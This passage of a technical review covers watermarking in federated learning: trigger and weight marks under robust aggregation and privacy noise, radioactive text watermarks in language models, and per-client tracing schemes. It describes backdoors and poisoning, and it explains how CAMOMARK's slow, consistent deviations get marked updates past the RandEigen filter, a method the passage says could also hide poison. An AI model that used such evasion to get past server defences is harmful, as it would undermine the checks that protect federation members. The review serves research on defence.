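| Aggregation rule | White-box detection rate | Black-box detection rate |
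|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 100% | 98.82% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 79.82% |
| Bulyan | 98.75% | 68.67% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.5% | 63.25% |

White-box marks survive much better than the triggers. A likely reason is that their penalty drops to zero once every bit reaches its margin, so later updates contain little that a filter could remove. The triggers need coordinated changes across many weights, and other clients' training on ordinary images continually counteracts those changes.

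However, the two columns have different chance match rates, 50% for bits and 10% for triggers. An unmarked model would match 78 of 80 bits about three times in $10^{21}$, and 50 of 80 triggers about four times in $10^{30}$. The triggers are therefore still the stronger evidence under trimmed mean, although they can withstand less later damage by a thief.

Marks could get past the filters more easily in this test than in Liu and colleagues' scheme. All ten clients had marks, so the filters couldn't compare a single marked update with nine clean ones.

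### A watermark that resembles poisoning

A harmful backdoor might make a classifier label a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, while a watermark might make it label a noise image as a cat. A careful server can't distinguish the two by inspecting the weights, so it has good reason to reject both. Even a well-meant backdoor can cause trouble. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that the hidden pattern leads to non-intuitive predictions.

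The secrecy requirement is that a client's update should look benign, and the more benign a backdoored update looks, the less the filter protects the federation. FedIPR's 63.25% is good for clients who want to prove ownership, but it is also a concern for the server because a hostile client might get a similar backdoor through. Li and colleagues measured how well the marks survived the filters, but not how well the same filters stopped harmful backdoors.

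A client could give its mark's triggers to the server, which could check that they are harmless and exempt them. The server would then know how to test for the mark and could train it away. If the client says only that it will mark the model and keeps the triggers secret, the server has to exempt an update it can't check, and an attacker could ask for the same exemption.

Encrypting updates keeps a client's triggers secret from the server, but it also prevents the server from using defensive aggregation. Lansari and colleagues note that encryption limits the server to linear operations, while trimmed mean has to sort values and Krum has to find the lowest score. A hostile client could then send an update scaled up tenfold as easily as the owner could. This risk may be acceptable for five hospitals bound by a contract, but hardly for thousands of anonymous phones. Encryption also fails to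 protect the triggers if a client gives the server the decryption key.

A white-box mark avoids most of the conflict, since it passes through the filters almost intact and doesn't train the model to give wrong answers. But verification requires the suspect's weights, and marks like FedIPR's reach the capacity limit when many clients want one. A white-box mark is still the best of the three options for a federation that needs filters and can obtain those weights.

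### Noise added for privacy

Generality requires a mark to work alongside a federation's other protections, and differential privacy is a useful test of this. Differential privacy limits how much a training result can reveal about one person's data. Adding or removing that data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small failure probability $\delta$. To achieve this, clients usually clip their updates, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, and add random noise. If the limit equals the length of an ordinary update, clipping completely cancels the scaling used by Liu and colleagues.

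Li and colleagues tested only the effect of noise on FedIPR. Their ten clients added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to their models before sending them. As $\sigma$ rose, accuracy fell severely, but both detection rates dropped only a little as long as accuracy stayed above 85%. (This limit can apply only to CIFAR-10, because the unmarked CIFAR-100 model reaches just 76.5%.) With $\sigma=0.003$, accuracy and both marks held up well. The worst detection rates with 80 bits or 80 triggers per client were:

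| Task | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 96.25% | 97.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 91.25% | 93.75% |

Unlike defensive aggregation, noise hardly affects the triggers, because it doesn't single out unusual updates and averaging reduces it. With ten clients, noise of 0.003 per weight shrinks to about 0.001 in the global model. A white-box bit that sums all 896 of AlexNet's scales, with key entries of typical size 1, shifts by only about 0.03 in a round.

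But Li and colleagues don't state $\varepsilon$, and $\sigma$ alone doesn't determine it. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ in a single round, the standard formula for Gaussian noise requires $\sigma$ to be about 4.8 times the maximum length of an update. With $\sigma=0.003$, a client would have to shrink its entire update, across more than two million weights, to a length of about 0.0006, which would contribute almost nothing to training or to a mark. FedIPR tolerates moderate noise, but strong privacy for each client's update would require much more noise or much shorter updates. Protecting updates over Li and colleagues' 200 rounds of training would require even more noise or even shorter updates.

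## Secrecy for language models: watermarked text and a filtering server

A backdoor mark teaches the model wrong answers, so a server can reasonably treat it as an attack. Clients that train a language model together can instead put the watermark in their training text. The text still reads normally, but it uses words from secret lists slightly more often than ordinary text does, and a model trained on it learns to do the same. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls such text radioactive because it leaves a faint trace in the models trained on it.

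### From word lists to a p-value

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. In KGW, a widely used watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" list that contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, often a quarter. The generator adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. With $\delta=3$, the odds of drawing a green token rise by a factor of $e^3\approx20$, so a probability of 25% becomes 87%. Adding $\delta$ has little effect where only one word fits. Because the list changes with the preceding tokens, no single word becomes conspicuous.

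Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Unmarked text contains a share of about $\gamma$. If $S$ of $N$ tokens are green, the p-value is

$$p=\sum_{s=S}^{N}\binom{N}{s}\gamma^{s}(1-\gamma)^{N-s}$$

This is the probability that unmarked text would contain at least $S$ green tokens by luck. With $\gamma=0.25$, a hundred unmarked tokens should include about 25 green ones, and 45 would give a p-value of about $10^{-5}$. (A p-value is not the probability that the text is unmarked, which also depends on the other evidence.)

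To test a model, the mark's owner feeds marked text through it and checks whether the model's most likely token at each position is green. Marked text works best because the lists for different contexts are unrelated, so the trace shows up only in contexts that also occurred in the training text. The trace is much weaker than the mark in the text itself. If 26% of a model's predictions are green instead of 25%, the p-value over 10,000 predictions is about 0.01, which is weak evidence. Over 225,000 predictions, the number Sander and colleagues scored in their main tests of this kind, it is below $10^{-27}$.

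With so many predictions, a small flaw in the test can make it wrongly flag a model that never trained on marked text. For example, a model may predict a green token only because it is copying from marked text in its context. Sander and colleagues therefore skip contexts that have already appeared. Without this rule, models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ when the test scored their written answers. With it, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false positives in a scheme called WaterMax. WaterMax doesn't apply its bias token by token, so a model with a similar style would also score too high, even if it had never trained on marked text.

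Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with seven billion parameters on 100,000 instructions and answers. When 5% of this text was marked, the p-value was below $10^{-5}$, even though they ran the test on other marked text from the same generator. If the tester could see only the model's finished answers, about 10% of the text had to be marked for reliable detection. Further training on human text weakened the trace, raising the p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, but did not erase it. *TextSeal* (2026) found that all three watermarks it tested carried over when one model learned to solve problems from another's marked solutions.

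### Proof that a client's data went into the model

*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) applies this method to federated learning. It aims to let a client show that the model was trained on the client's data, which is a narrower claim than owning the model. A client might want to show this if the server's operator later uses the model for something the client never agreed to. The client needs only its marked text, the key and a way to read the model's predictions, not triggers or wrong labels.

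A language model adds the watermark as it generates text, so a client can't add it directly to documents it already has. In the experiments, each marking client kept the questions or opening words from its own data and had a language model write new, marked text to follow them. A hospital that did this would replace its doctors' answers with model-written ones, and could later prove only that the federation had trained on those replacements. If a model rephrased the existing documents instead, the marked text would stay closer to the originals.

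*FedAttr* (2026) lets the owner of watermarked documents find out which clients trained on them. It identified every such client within five rounds without a false accusation, even under secure aggregation, and added 6.3% to the training time. *ProToken* (2026) traces individual answers from a federated language model to the clients that contributed to them, with an average accuracy of 98.6%.

### Thirty clients and a server that averages

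Huang and colleagues simulated 30 clients that held equal amounts of data and all trained in every round. Two, five or nine of them marked their text. The clients fine-tuned small open language models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. The training data came from C4, a collection of web text, or from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. A larger Pythia model wrote the marked text. The marking clients shared one key, and the main p-values come from their pooled text.

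With plain averaging and only two marking clients, the 410-million-parameter model trained on Alpaca gave a p-value of $5.0\times10^{-24}$. On C4, the watermark was easier to detect in larger models, with p-values of 0.17 for the smallest model, 0.0013 for the middle one and $2.4\times10^{-8}$ for the largest. With nine marking clients instead of two, the middle model's p-value on C4 dropped to $3.1\times10^{-14}$. The clients didn't have to pool their text, since each of the two could get a p-value of about $5\times10^{-5}$ from the largest C4 model using only its own text.

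These results depend on which watermark is used. KTH-ITS, a scheme designed to preserve the generator's word probabilities, left no trace in any of the models.

### RandEigen removes the trace

Huang and colleagues then had the server replace averaging with RandEigen, a filter that Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, designed to stop poisoning. It treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per weight and works as follows:

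1. The server finds the direction in which the updates differ most from each other.
2. It measures how far each update lies from the average in that direction.
3. It removes updates at random, with a probability proportional to that distance, so the farthest one always goes.
4. It repeats these steps until the largest spread stops shrinking or it reaches a limit, and averages the updates that are left.

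Trimmed mean, by contrast, treats each weight separately and can miss a pattern spread over many weights. Suppose a mark shifts each of a million weights by a tenth of the normal variation between clients. No single weight looks unusual. But if the weights vary independently, the total shift in the direction of the whole pattern is $0.1\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=100$ times the normal variation, and RandEigen searches for such directions.

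Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how far corrupted updates can move the result:

$$\lVert f(X)-\mu_S\rVert\leq\beta\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma_S\rVert}$$

Here $f(X)$ is the filtered average, $\mu_S$ is the mean of the clean updates and $\lVert\Sigma_S\rVert$ is their largest variance in any direction. For trimmed mean, $\beta$ grows with the square root of the number of weights, while for RandEigen it doesn't depend on the number of weights. The proof covers federations with fewer than a twelfth of the clients corrupted, but the filter also worked in tests with a fifth or more. In a federation of 20 clients that fine-tuned the language model BERT, four malicious clients planted a backdoor that worked every time under averaging and 6.6% of the time under RandEigen. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

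It was just as effective against the watermarks. The table shows p-values with two marking clients.

| Training text | Parameters | Averaging | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 160 million | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | 0.55 |
| C4 | 410 million | $2.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0.61 |
| Alpaca | 160 million | $1.6\times10^{-11}$ | 0.23 |
| Alpaca | 410 million | $5.0\times10^{-24}$ | 0.28 |

Huang and colleagues describe the server as an adversary trying to remove the evidence. But a server that uses RandEigen only to stop poisoning would remove the marks too. Their server, though, has the advantage of knowing what fraction of the clients mark their text.

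About half of the updates the filter removed came from unmarked clients. It checks each layer of the model separately, and with nine marking clients, it dropped roughly eight of the 21 unmarked clients from an average layer. This barely affected the model, whose loss on test text rose from 3.1605 to 3.1621. However, all the clients had drawn their data from the same source, so the remaining ones could make up for those that the filter dropped. If the clients were hospitals with different patients, losing eight of them could do much more damage.

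### Why the filter catches stronger marks more often

A larger bonus $\delta$ makes the text less like ordinary text, which also makes the updates less like ordinary updates. The marking clients' updates also resemble each other, so they point in a common direction and increase the spread that RandEigen tests for.

Huang and colleagues gave every client text written by the same model, so that only the watermark set the marking clients apart. The last column shows how many of the marking clients' updates passed the filter, averaged over the layers.

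| Bonus $\delta$ | p-value, averaging | p-value, RandEigen | Updates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mark) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 60.2% |
| 1 | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.37 | 21.6% |
| 3 | $1.0\times10^{-18}$ | 0.27 | 1.0% |
| 5 | $3.4\times10^{-12}$ | 0.79 | 0.7% |

The first row is the baseline for an ordinary client. About 93% of the updates the filter removed in that row came from the 28 clients outside the marking group, who make up 93% of the federation, so it was removing updates at random. At $\delta=1$, the marking clients passed about a third as often, which was already too seldom to leave a detectable trace. No strength in the table works under RandEigen. A very strong mark doesn't help even under averaging, because it turns the text into loosely connected words that are harder for a model to learn.

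The other clients would probably train on text written by people. Huang and colleagues tested this with $\delta=0$, so that the "marking" clients had machine-written text but no watermark. Only 0.7% of their updates passed the filter, compared with 60.2% when everyone used machine-written text. Generating the text with a different degree of randomness had nearly the same effect, with 1.8% passing. A less conspicuous watermark therefore can't solve the problem alone, because the filter would remove most of the client's updates even if the text had no watermark. It would also remove most updates from a clinic that trains on machine-written summaries for reasons unrelated to watermarking.

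### CAMOMARK: small deviations that add up

A year later, the same team proposed CAMOMARK, a scheme for getting past the filter, in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026). They reason that the deviation needed to leave a trace must be consistent but can be small. CAMOMARK therefore keeps each update close to what an ordinary client would send and builds up the trace over many rounds of training.

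Suppose the mark moves the model by 0.1 in the same direction every round, while ordinary variation moves it by about 1 at random. In any one round, the mark is too small to distinguish from the noise. After 300 rounds, the mark has moved the model by 30, but the random steps have typically moved it by only $\sqrt{300}\approx17$ because they partly cancel out. In real training, later updates can undo earlier ones, but the principle is the same.

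The tests again used 30 clients, two of which marked their text. This time those two had separate keys and ran separate tests, so the text marked with each key was only 3.3% of the training data. The other 28 clients trained on ordinary human text. The models were Pythia with 410 million parameters, Qwen with 600 million and LLaMA with one billion, and the data came from Alpaca or OpenWebText, another collection of web text. The table compares the usual KGW mark with CAMOMARK. Where the two clients tested separately, it shows the median of their p-values.

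| Data and model | KGW, averaging | KGW, RandEigen | CAMOMARK, RandEigen | CAMOMARK, RandEigen, clients pool keys and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Pythia | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.41 | 0.017 | 0.00077 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | $8.8\times10^{-60}$ | 0.39 | 0.018 | $4.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| Alpaca, LLaMA | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0.82 | 0.0036 | 0.000033 |
| OpenWebText, Pythia | $8.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.84 | 0.039 | 0.00083 |
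| OpenWebText, Qwen | $7.4\times10^{-48}$ | 0.41 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |
| OpenWebText, LLaMA | $2.7\times10^{-13}$ | 0.51 | 0.046 | 0.0038 |

All six median p-values for CAMOMARK are below 0.05, the threshold that Huang and colleagues use for detection, while the ordinary mark fails in every case under RandEigen. But a client that hides its mark to pass as benign loses most of its evidence. For Qwen on Alpaca, the p-value is $10^{-59}$ with the ordinary mark and averaging, and 0.018 with CAMOMARK and RandEigen.

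Results also differed widely between clients, which the medians don't show. The best result for Qwen on Alpaca was $1.5\times10^{-7}$. With two clients and a median of 0.018, the other client's result works out to about 0.036. For LLaMA on OpenWebText, the median was 0.046, so one client may well have missed the threshold.

Clients get much stronger evidence by pooling their keys and text, but they then have to cooperate, and they prove only that they contributed as a group. The pooled evidence usually got stronger with more marking clients. With four, the p-value for Qwen on Alpaca was $5.1\times10^{-11}$. For Pythia, however, the p-value rose from 0.00077 with two marking clients to 0.10 with three, which fails the test, and was 0.025 with four.

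### Removal, cost and accuracy

Someone who wants to misuse the finished model can still try to erase the trace. Huang and colleagues tried to do this by training the model further on similar or different text, pruning 20% or 40% of its weights, and distilling it.

A client testing alone could still detect the trace in 33 of 54 combinations of model, data and attack. Most of the failures involved Pythia, or LLaMA trained on OpenWebText. Qwen missed the threshold only once, with a p-value of 0.074 on OpenWebText after the heavier pruning, although Huang and colleagues describe it as robust to every attack. Many of the p-values were just below 0.05 before any attack, so slight damage pushed them over. When the two clients pooled their evidence, they could detect the trace in all 54 cases, and the highest p-value was 0.025.

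CAMOMARK requires extra computation from the client, which takes up to 20 seconds per batch of text for Pythia. Clients repeat it only every fifth round on Alpaca and every tenth on OpenWebText. In the Alpaca setting, each client has 1,280 examples, or 40 batches, and repeats the computation in 60 of the 300 rounds. The total is as much as 13 hours per watermarking client, for a model far smaller than those in commercial use. This could be practical for a hospital with its own graphics processors, but not for a phone.

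The effect on accuracy was mostly small. Huang and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%. The loss looks larger for Qwen trained on Alpaca, which answered 34.9% of a set of exam questions correctly with ordinary data and averaging, but 27.9% with CAMOMARK and RandEigen. The researchers attribute the general losses to the filter, which also drops useful updates. But Qwen scored 33.2% with the ordinary KGW mark and the same filter, so the filter accounts for only a small part of this drop. Some of the drop may be chance, because Qwen scored 38.1% with KGW and averaging, which is higher than its score with no mark.

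### How much a p-value of 0.046 proves

At a threshold of 0.05, the test flags one innocent model in 20. If 30 clients each tested an innocent model with their own key, the chance of at least one match would be almost 80%. To keep that chance near 5%, each client would need a p-value below about 0.0017, and none of the six medians is that low. By contrast, even the lowest detection rates in FedIPR corresponded to a false-match chance of about $10^{-17}$. Huang and colleagues present their p-values as statistical evidence, not as proof of ownership or of a breach of law. A value of 0.046 might justify asking the operator for training records, but would be a poor basis for a lawsuit.

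The researchers also selected keys that gave a p-value of roughly 0.5 before training. This prevents a p-value that was already low by chance from being counted as a success, but it doesn't show how often a model that wasn't trained on the marked text would give a p-value below 0.05. A real client would also have to register its key and its marked text before training.

Nearly all the CAMOMARK tests used RandEigen as the filter. This was a demanding choice, since ordinary marks survived two older filters of the same general kind. CAMOMARK also survived those filters in a brief check with Pythia on Alpaca. But RandEigen was designed before CAMOMARK existed, and a server operator who knows about the scheme might look for deviations that persist over many rounds instead of checking each round separately. The tests also used a small federation of 30 clients. With 3,000, one client's text would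 be about 0.03% of the training data, a hundredth of the share in these tests.

The evidence is least settled for clients that hold different kinds of data. Huang and colleagues mixed Alpaca and OpenWebText in different proportions for each client and replaced RandEigen with a method that blends similar updates before applying a variant of Krum. CAMOMARK gave Pythia p-values between 0.000086 and 0.010, with the lowest where the clients differed most, as expected, since unusual updates stand out less among varied ones. In the same setting, RandEigen sometimes removed every update in a round, leaving the server nothing to average. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that RandEigen may be impractical for the federations that have most to gain from combining different data.

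### The same disguise could hide poison

A marked update that passes as benign has, from the server's perspective, got through its defences with a hidden purpose. Lee and colleagues had already cautioned that their bound may not stop an attack that barely biases any single round but still reaches its goal over time. CAMOMARK works on the same principle, though its purpose is harmless.

This doesn't prove that a harmful backdoor would get through the same way. The surviving trace was so faint that a client must score many predictions to find it, whereas a backdoor has to work reliably whenever its trigger appears. But a backdoor only has to affect a few rare inputs, while a text watermark changes word choices throughout. Huang and colleagues did not test a harmful payload. Their ethics section discusses false attribution, missed misuse and servers that learn to remove marks, but not clients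 who use the same disguise to poison the model.

Secure aggregation, like encryption, would stop the server from filtering out text marks, but also from filtering out poison. If the server does filter, better detection of slow, consistent deviations would probably remove CAMOMARK's traces along with any poison. Showing the server a text mark for inspection also gives up more privacy than showing it a trigger set, because the client would have to hand over training text that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

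## A shared mark plus one for each client: FedTracker and FedOT

If the server adds the watermark after filtering and combining the clients' updates, it never has to let a suspicious update through. It can also put a different mark in each copy before sending it out. FedTracker (2022, revised 2024), by Shao and colleagues, does this for image classifiers, and FedOT (June 2026) does it for image generators. In both schemes, each copy carries a group mark shared by all copies, which shows that the model came from the federation, and a unique message that identifies the client that received it.

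Capacity matters less here than in FedIPR, where one model has to hold every client's message. Each copy needs room only for its recipient's message, however many clients there are. Other clients' messages are a problem, because a copy that contains several messages points to several clients.

### One round of FedTracker

After the usual local training and averaging, the server takes three more steps:

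1. It trains the average on a secret trigger set, made in the same way as WAFFLE's, until enough answers match.
2. It makes one copy per client and writes that client's message into the copy's normalisation scales, the parameters that FedIPR also uses.
3. It sends each copy to its client.

After a leak, the group first queries the suspect model with the triggers. If enough answers match, it reads the client's message from the weights to find the leaker. If the thief never reveals the weights, the group can use FedTracker to prove ownership but not to identify the leaker.

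### Writing triggers without ruining the model

Tekgul and colleagues found that WAFFLE lowered VGG16's accuracy by at most 0.63 percentage points. When Shao and colleagues repeated the test with batch normalisation layers added to the networks, WAFFLE made the networks useless. These layers rescale their inputs using averages from the current images. Triggers made of noise have very different averages from photographs, so retraining on triggers alone disturbs every later calculation.

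| CIFAR-10, 50 clients | Accuracy, no mark | Accuracy, WAFFLE | Accuracy, FedTracker | FedTracker's triggers answered as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.05% | 30.70% | 84.32% | 82.68% |
| VGG-16 | 89.04% | 25.66% | 88.63% | 99.12% |

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure of WAFFLE on ResNet-18, which also has such layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 84.6%, but the mark scored only 0.29 on its own detection measure.

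FedTracker's remedy comes from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network a new task without making it forget an old one. The usual method stores examples of the old task and checks each training step against them. The server has no examples, so Shao and colleagues have it store the direction of past training instead. It adds up the clients' averaged gradients from all rounds so far. (A gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way.) Call this sum $m$ and the gradient of the trigger loss $g$. If $\langle g,m\rangle\geq0$, the two tasks roughly agree and the server uses $g$ as it is. Otherwise it replaces $g$ with the nearest direction that doesn't work against $m$:

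$$\tilde g=g-\frac{\langle g,m\rangle}{\langle m,m\rangle}\,m$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with $m=(3,4)$ and $g=(2,-4)$. Their product is $6-16=-10$, so a step along $g$ would undo some of the clients' training. The corrected gradient is $(2,-4)+0.4\times(3,4)=(3.2,-2.4)$, whose product with $m$ is zero. The server still makes progress on the triggers, but more slowly. The printed pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. It gives $m$ the opposite sign and puts nearly all the weight on the latest round, although Shao and colleagues explain that single rounds are too unstable to rely on.

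The server also freezes the normalisation layers while it trains on triggers, which keeps the clients' messages unchanged. Freezing is probably the main reason the model stays accurate, since removing the continual-learning step lowered accuracy by at most 3.21 points, whereas WAFFLE lost more than 50.

Shao and colleagues report a total accuracy loss of at most 1%. VGG-16's loss of 0.41 points is consistent with this, but the AlexNet figures in the table differ by 1.73 points.

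### Messages that are hard to confuse

Each client's message has 128 bits by default. The server chooses the messages so that the two most similar ones differ in as many positions as possible. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so the server uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best sets found so far.

Any two of the messages 000000, 111100 and 001111 differ in four positions. If one bit of a copy flips, the copy differs from its own message in one position and from the others in at least three. Karim and colleagues state the general rule that the closest message is certainly the right one if twice the number of errors is smaller than the smallest number of positions in which two messages differ. After $d$ errors, a wrong message that differs from the right one in $D$ positions still differs from the damaged copy in at least $D-d$ positions, which exceeds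 $d$ when $2d<D$.

In FedTracker, though, choosing messages that differ widely probably helps little, because each client also has its own random key. Reading client A's copy with client B's key gives a roughly random string, which matches B's message in about half the positions regardless of how much the two clients' messages differ. Separation matters much more in FedOT, where the same network extracts every client's message.

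FedTracker's greater problem is that averaging leaves traces of every client's message in the next global model. Shao and colleagues worry that a copy could then match two clients equally well. FedIPR used its theorem to guarantee room for all the messages, but they recommend having more message bits in total than scales so that the guarantee no longer holds. This is weak protection because, by Cover's count, random messages usually still fit until their total bits reach twice the number of scales, and two clients' messages have far fewer bits than that. The server also stops writing a message once its score passes a threshold, which limits how strongly the message enters the average.

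Shao and colleagues also replace the plain count of matching bits with a finer score:

$$\mathrm{FSS}_i=\sum_{j}\min(\delta,\ b_{ij}f_{ij})$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the weighted sum that client $i$'s key gives for bit $j$, $f_{ij}$ is the intended sign (+1 or −1), and $\delta$ caps each bit's contribution. If two clients both match 120 bits, the one whose sums lie further on the correct side of zero scores higher. The tracer names the client with the highest score.

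With this score, the tracer identified the right client for every copy, in federations of 10 to 50 clients, on four networks and with messages of 64 to 512 bits. Counting bits was equally accurate in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the other two, its accuracy fell to 90% for VGG-16 with 20 clients and to 23.3% for ResNet-18 with 30. Ties caused by leftover messages could explain the larger drop, but not why it happened only with 30 clients, since counting bits identified every ResNet-18 copy correctly with 50.

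The finer score is harder to defend in a dispute. Anyone can calculate the probability of matching a given number of bits by chance, but the distribution of the finer score depends on the weights. The server could estimate that distribution by scoring the suspect model against thousands of unused keys and messages. The estimate would still somewhat understate the risk of accusing an innocent client, because innocent clients' messages also left traces in the shared model.

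### What survives in a FedTracker copy

Thirty more passes of training on one client's data and compressing the weights to 8 bits each barely changed the scores of the clients' messages. When a thief wrote a random message into the same scales, the typical score fell to about 0.7, but tracing still identified the right client for all 50 copies.

The group mark is easier to damage:

| Attack | Accuracy, before → after | Triggers answered as intended |
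|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, AlexNet, 10 clients | 85.9% → 74.4% | 100% → 72% |
| Neural Cleanse, AlexNet, 20 clients | 84.0% → 79.7% | 96% → 77% |
| FeatureRE (another backdoor remover), VGG-16, 10 clients | 89.6% → 83.4% | 99% → 87% |
| Pruning raised from 5% to 50%, VGG-16, even data | 89.7% → 84.4% | 100% → 83% |
| The same, very uneven data | 83.7% → 81.1% | 84% → 52% |

In the last row, the thief loses less than three points of accuracy, and the 52 matching triggers are only a little above the 47 that Tekgul and colleagues required. This case deserves more weight than the others because uneven data are normal in real federations.

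Distillation, which Shao and colleagues didn't test, defeats the tracing. Karim and colleagues retested FedTracker with ten clients, on CIFAR-10 and on classifying interference with satellite navigation. Tracing was again perfect on intact copies. After 80 passes of distillation, tracing identified the right client 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

### An image generator marked in its decoder

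Stable Diffusion and similar generators make an image in two stages. A large network called a U-Net turns random noise into a compact code that fits the prompt, and a decoder turns the code into pixels. During training, an encoder turns real images into codes for the U-Net to learn from. When clients fine-tune such a model together, they normally train only the U-Net and leave the encoder and decoder unchanged.

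*FedOT* puts the marks in the decoder for this reason. Clients' training doesn't weaken the marks, averaging doesn't mix them, and the server has to write each one only once, before training starts. Writing a mark takes about five minutes per client on one graphics card, or just over four hours for 50 clients. Every image also passes through the decoder, so the tracer can read the message from a published picture without access to the weights.

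Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues introduced the technique in *The Stable Signature* (2023). They train an extractor network to read a string of bits from any image, then adjust the decoder until the extractor finds the intended string in every image the decoder produces. A second penalty keeps the images close to the originals.

The string has $n=48$ bits. All clients share the first $r=16$, and the remaining $n-r=32$ form a suffix unique to each client. If $s$ is the string read from an image and $s^{(i)}$ is client $i$'s string, the tracer first tests the prefix and then looks for the closest suffix:

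$$\mathrm{Match}\big(s_{1:r},\,s^{(i)}_{1:r}\big)\geq0.69,\qquad j=\arg\max_i\ \mathrm{Match}\big(s_{r+1:n},\,s^{(i)}_{r+1:n}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Match}$ is the share of equal bits, and $j$ is the client that the tracer identifies. A good reason to test the prefix first is that it survives some attacks that destroy the suffix. The stated reason is efficiency, which isn't very convincing because comparing 32 bits with a few thousand stored strings takes almost no time.

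In the main tests, five clients fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images. With the recommended settings, the extractor read 94.7% of the prefix bits and 91.0% of the suffix bits correctly. Increasing the number of clients from five to 20 lowered accuracy over all 48 bits only from 92.2% to 91.0% and hardly changed image quality. Editing the images lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% with JPEG compression and 77.8% with cropping and brightening combined.

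### Stopping a thief from swapping the decoder

Anyone can download an unmarked Stable Diffusion decoder and use it in place of the marked one. Without further protection, this removes the mark completely, and the pictures look just as good.

To prevent this, the server changes the code that the U-Net passes to the decoder. It retrains the encoder to produce altered codes, then retrains the decoder to turn those codes back into normal pictures. The clients' U-Nets gradually learn to produce altered codes too, which a standard decoder decodes incorrectly. The server does this retraining once per federation, and it takes about 24 hours on four graphics cards.

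*FedOT* compares three fixed changes to the code that the encoder gives each image. Translation adds a constant $c$ to every number in the code, and mirroring multiplies the code by −1. The third, called negative, is the recommended one, and it gives each image the code of its photographic negative. Adding new random noise each time failed because the decoder can't learn to undo a change that keeps varying.

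The table gives the FID of the generated images, which measures how much they differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). In the last column, the thief knows which change the server made and tries to reverse it. The public model scores 22.99 without any federated training.

| Change to the code | Marked model | After swapping the decoder | After swapping and reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
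| None | 16.69 | 17.05 | – |
| Translation, $c=5$ | 19.68 | 20.75 | 22.84 |
| Translation, $c=11$ | 22.43 | 92.50 | – |
| Mirror | 21.48 | 70.62 | 23.93 |
| Negative | 20.37 | 40.54 | 25.07 |

An attack counts as a failure if the stolen model ends up worse than the public one. The negative and mirrored versions resist attack by this standard, although a thief who inverts the colours again gets a model within about two points of the public one. Translation with $c=5$ does not resist even a simple swap.

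This protection greatly reduces the benefit of training for honest clients. Federated training improved the FID by 6.3 points without it but by only 2.6 with the negative version, a reduction of nearly three fifths. In a second experiment, on the Flickr30K photographs, all the protected models scored between 27 and 29 or worse, while the public model scored 22.06, so by this measure the clients would have done better to use the public model without training it.

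The tests also leave out a promising attack. Clients need the altered encoder for training, so a thief has it too. He could take a clean public decoder and train it to turn the encoder's codes back into pictures, much as the server did. In the closest experiment, the attacker trained the marked decoder further on clean images. After 300 passes, the FID had risen from below 22 to above 26.

### How many bits a name needs

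Five bits distinguish 32 clients and six distinguish 64, so 50 clients need at least six. With only six, a single wrong bit usually turns one client's message into another's. If each bit is right 91% of the time, as in the suffixes above, all six are right in 57% of images.

The other 26 bits of a 32-bit suffix provide room for errors. Suppose the tracer names a client only if at least 28 of the 32 bits match. A random string passes this test for one particular client with probability

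$$p=2^{-32}\sum_{e=0}^{4}\binom{32}{e}=\frac{41{,}449}{2^{32}}\approx9.7\times10^{-6}$$

where $e$ is the number of wrong bits. For a match with any of 50 clients, the probability is at most $50p\approx4.8\times10^{-4}$, or about one in 2,000. With 10,000 clients the limit would be nearly 10%, and the tracer would need a stricter rule or a longer suffix.

The rule also misses some leaks. At 91% accuracy with independent errors, about 84% of a leaker's images have four or fewer wrong bits. For cropped and brightened images, this share falls to about 13%, so the tracer would often need several images.

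The server can also choose suffixes that differ in many places, using the same kind of search as FedTracker. In simulations with *FedOT*, random suffixes "collided" in about 0.35% of cases, while the search avoided collisions for up to 1,000 clients. The probability that two random 32-bit strings differ in at most eight places is also 0.35%. If that is what a collision means, the optimised suffixes differ in at least nine places, so the closest match is always right with up to four errors, the same number that the 28-bit rule allows.

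### Why the closest match needs a minimum score

Neither FedTracker nor FedOT sets such a minimum for individual clients. Once a model or image passes the group test, the tracer names the closest client, however poor the match. If an image's suffix is pure noise, there is about a 72% chance that at least one of 50 innocent clients will match 22 or more of its 32 bits (at least 69%), which can look like a good match.

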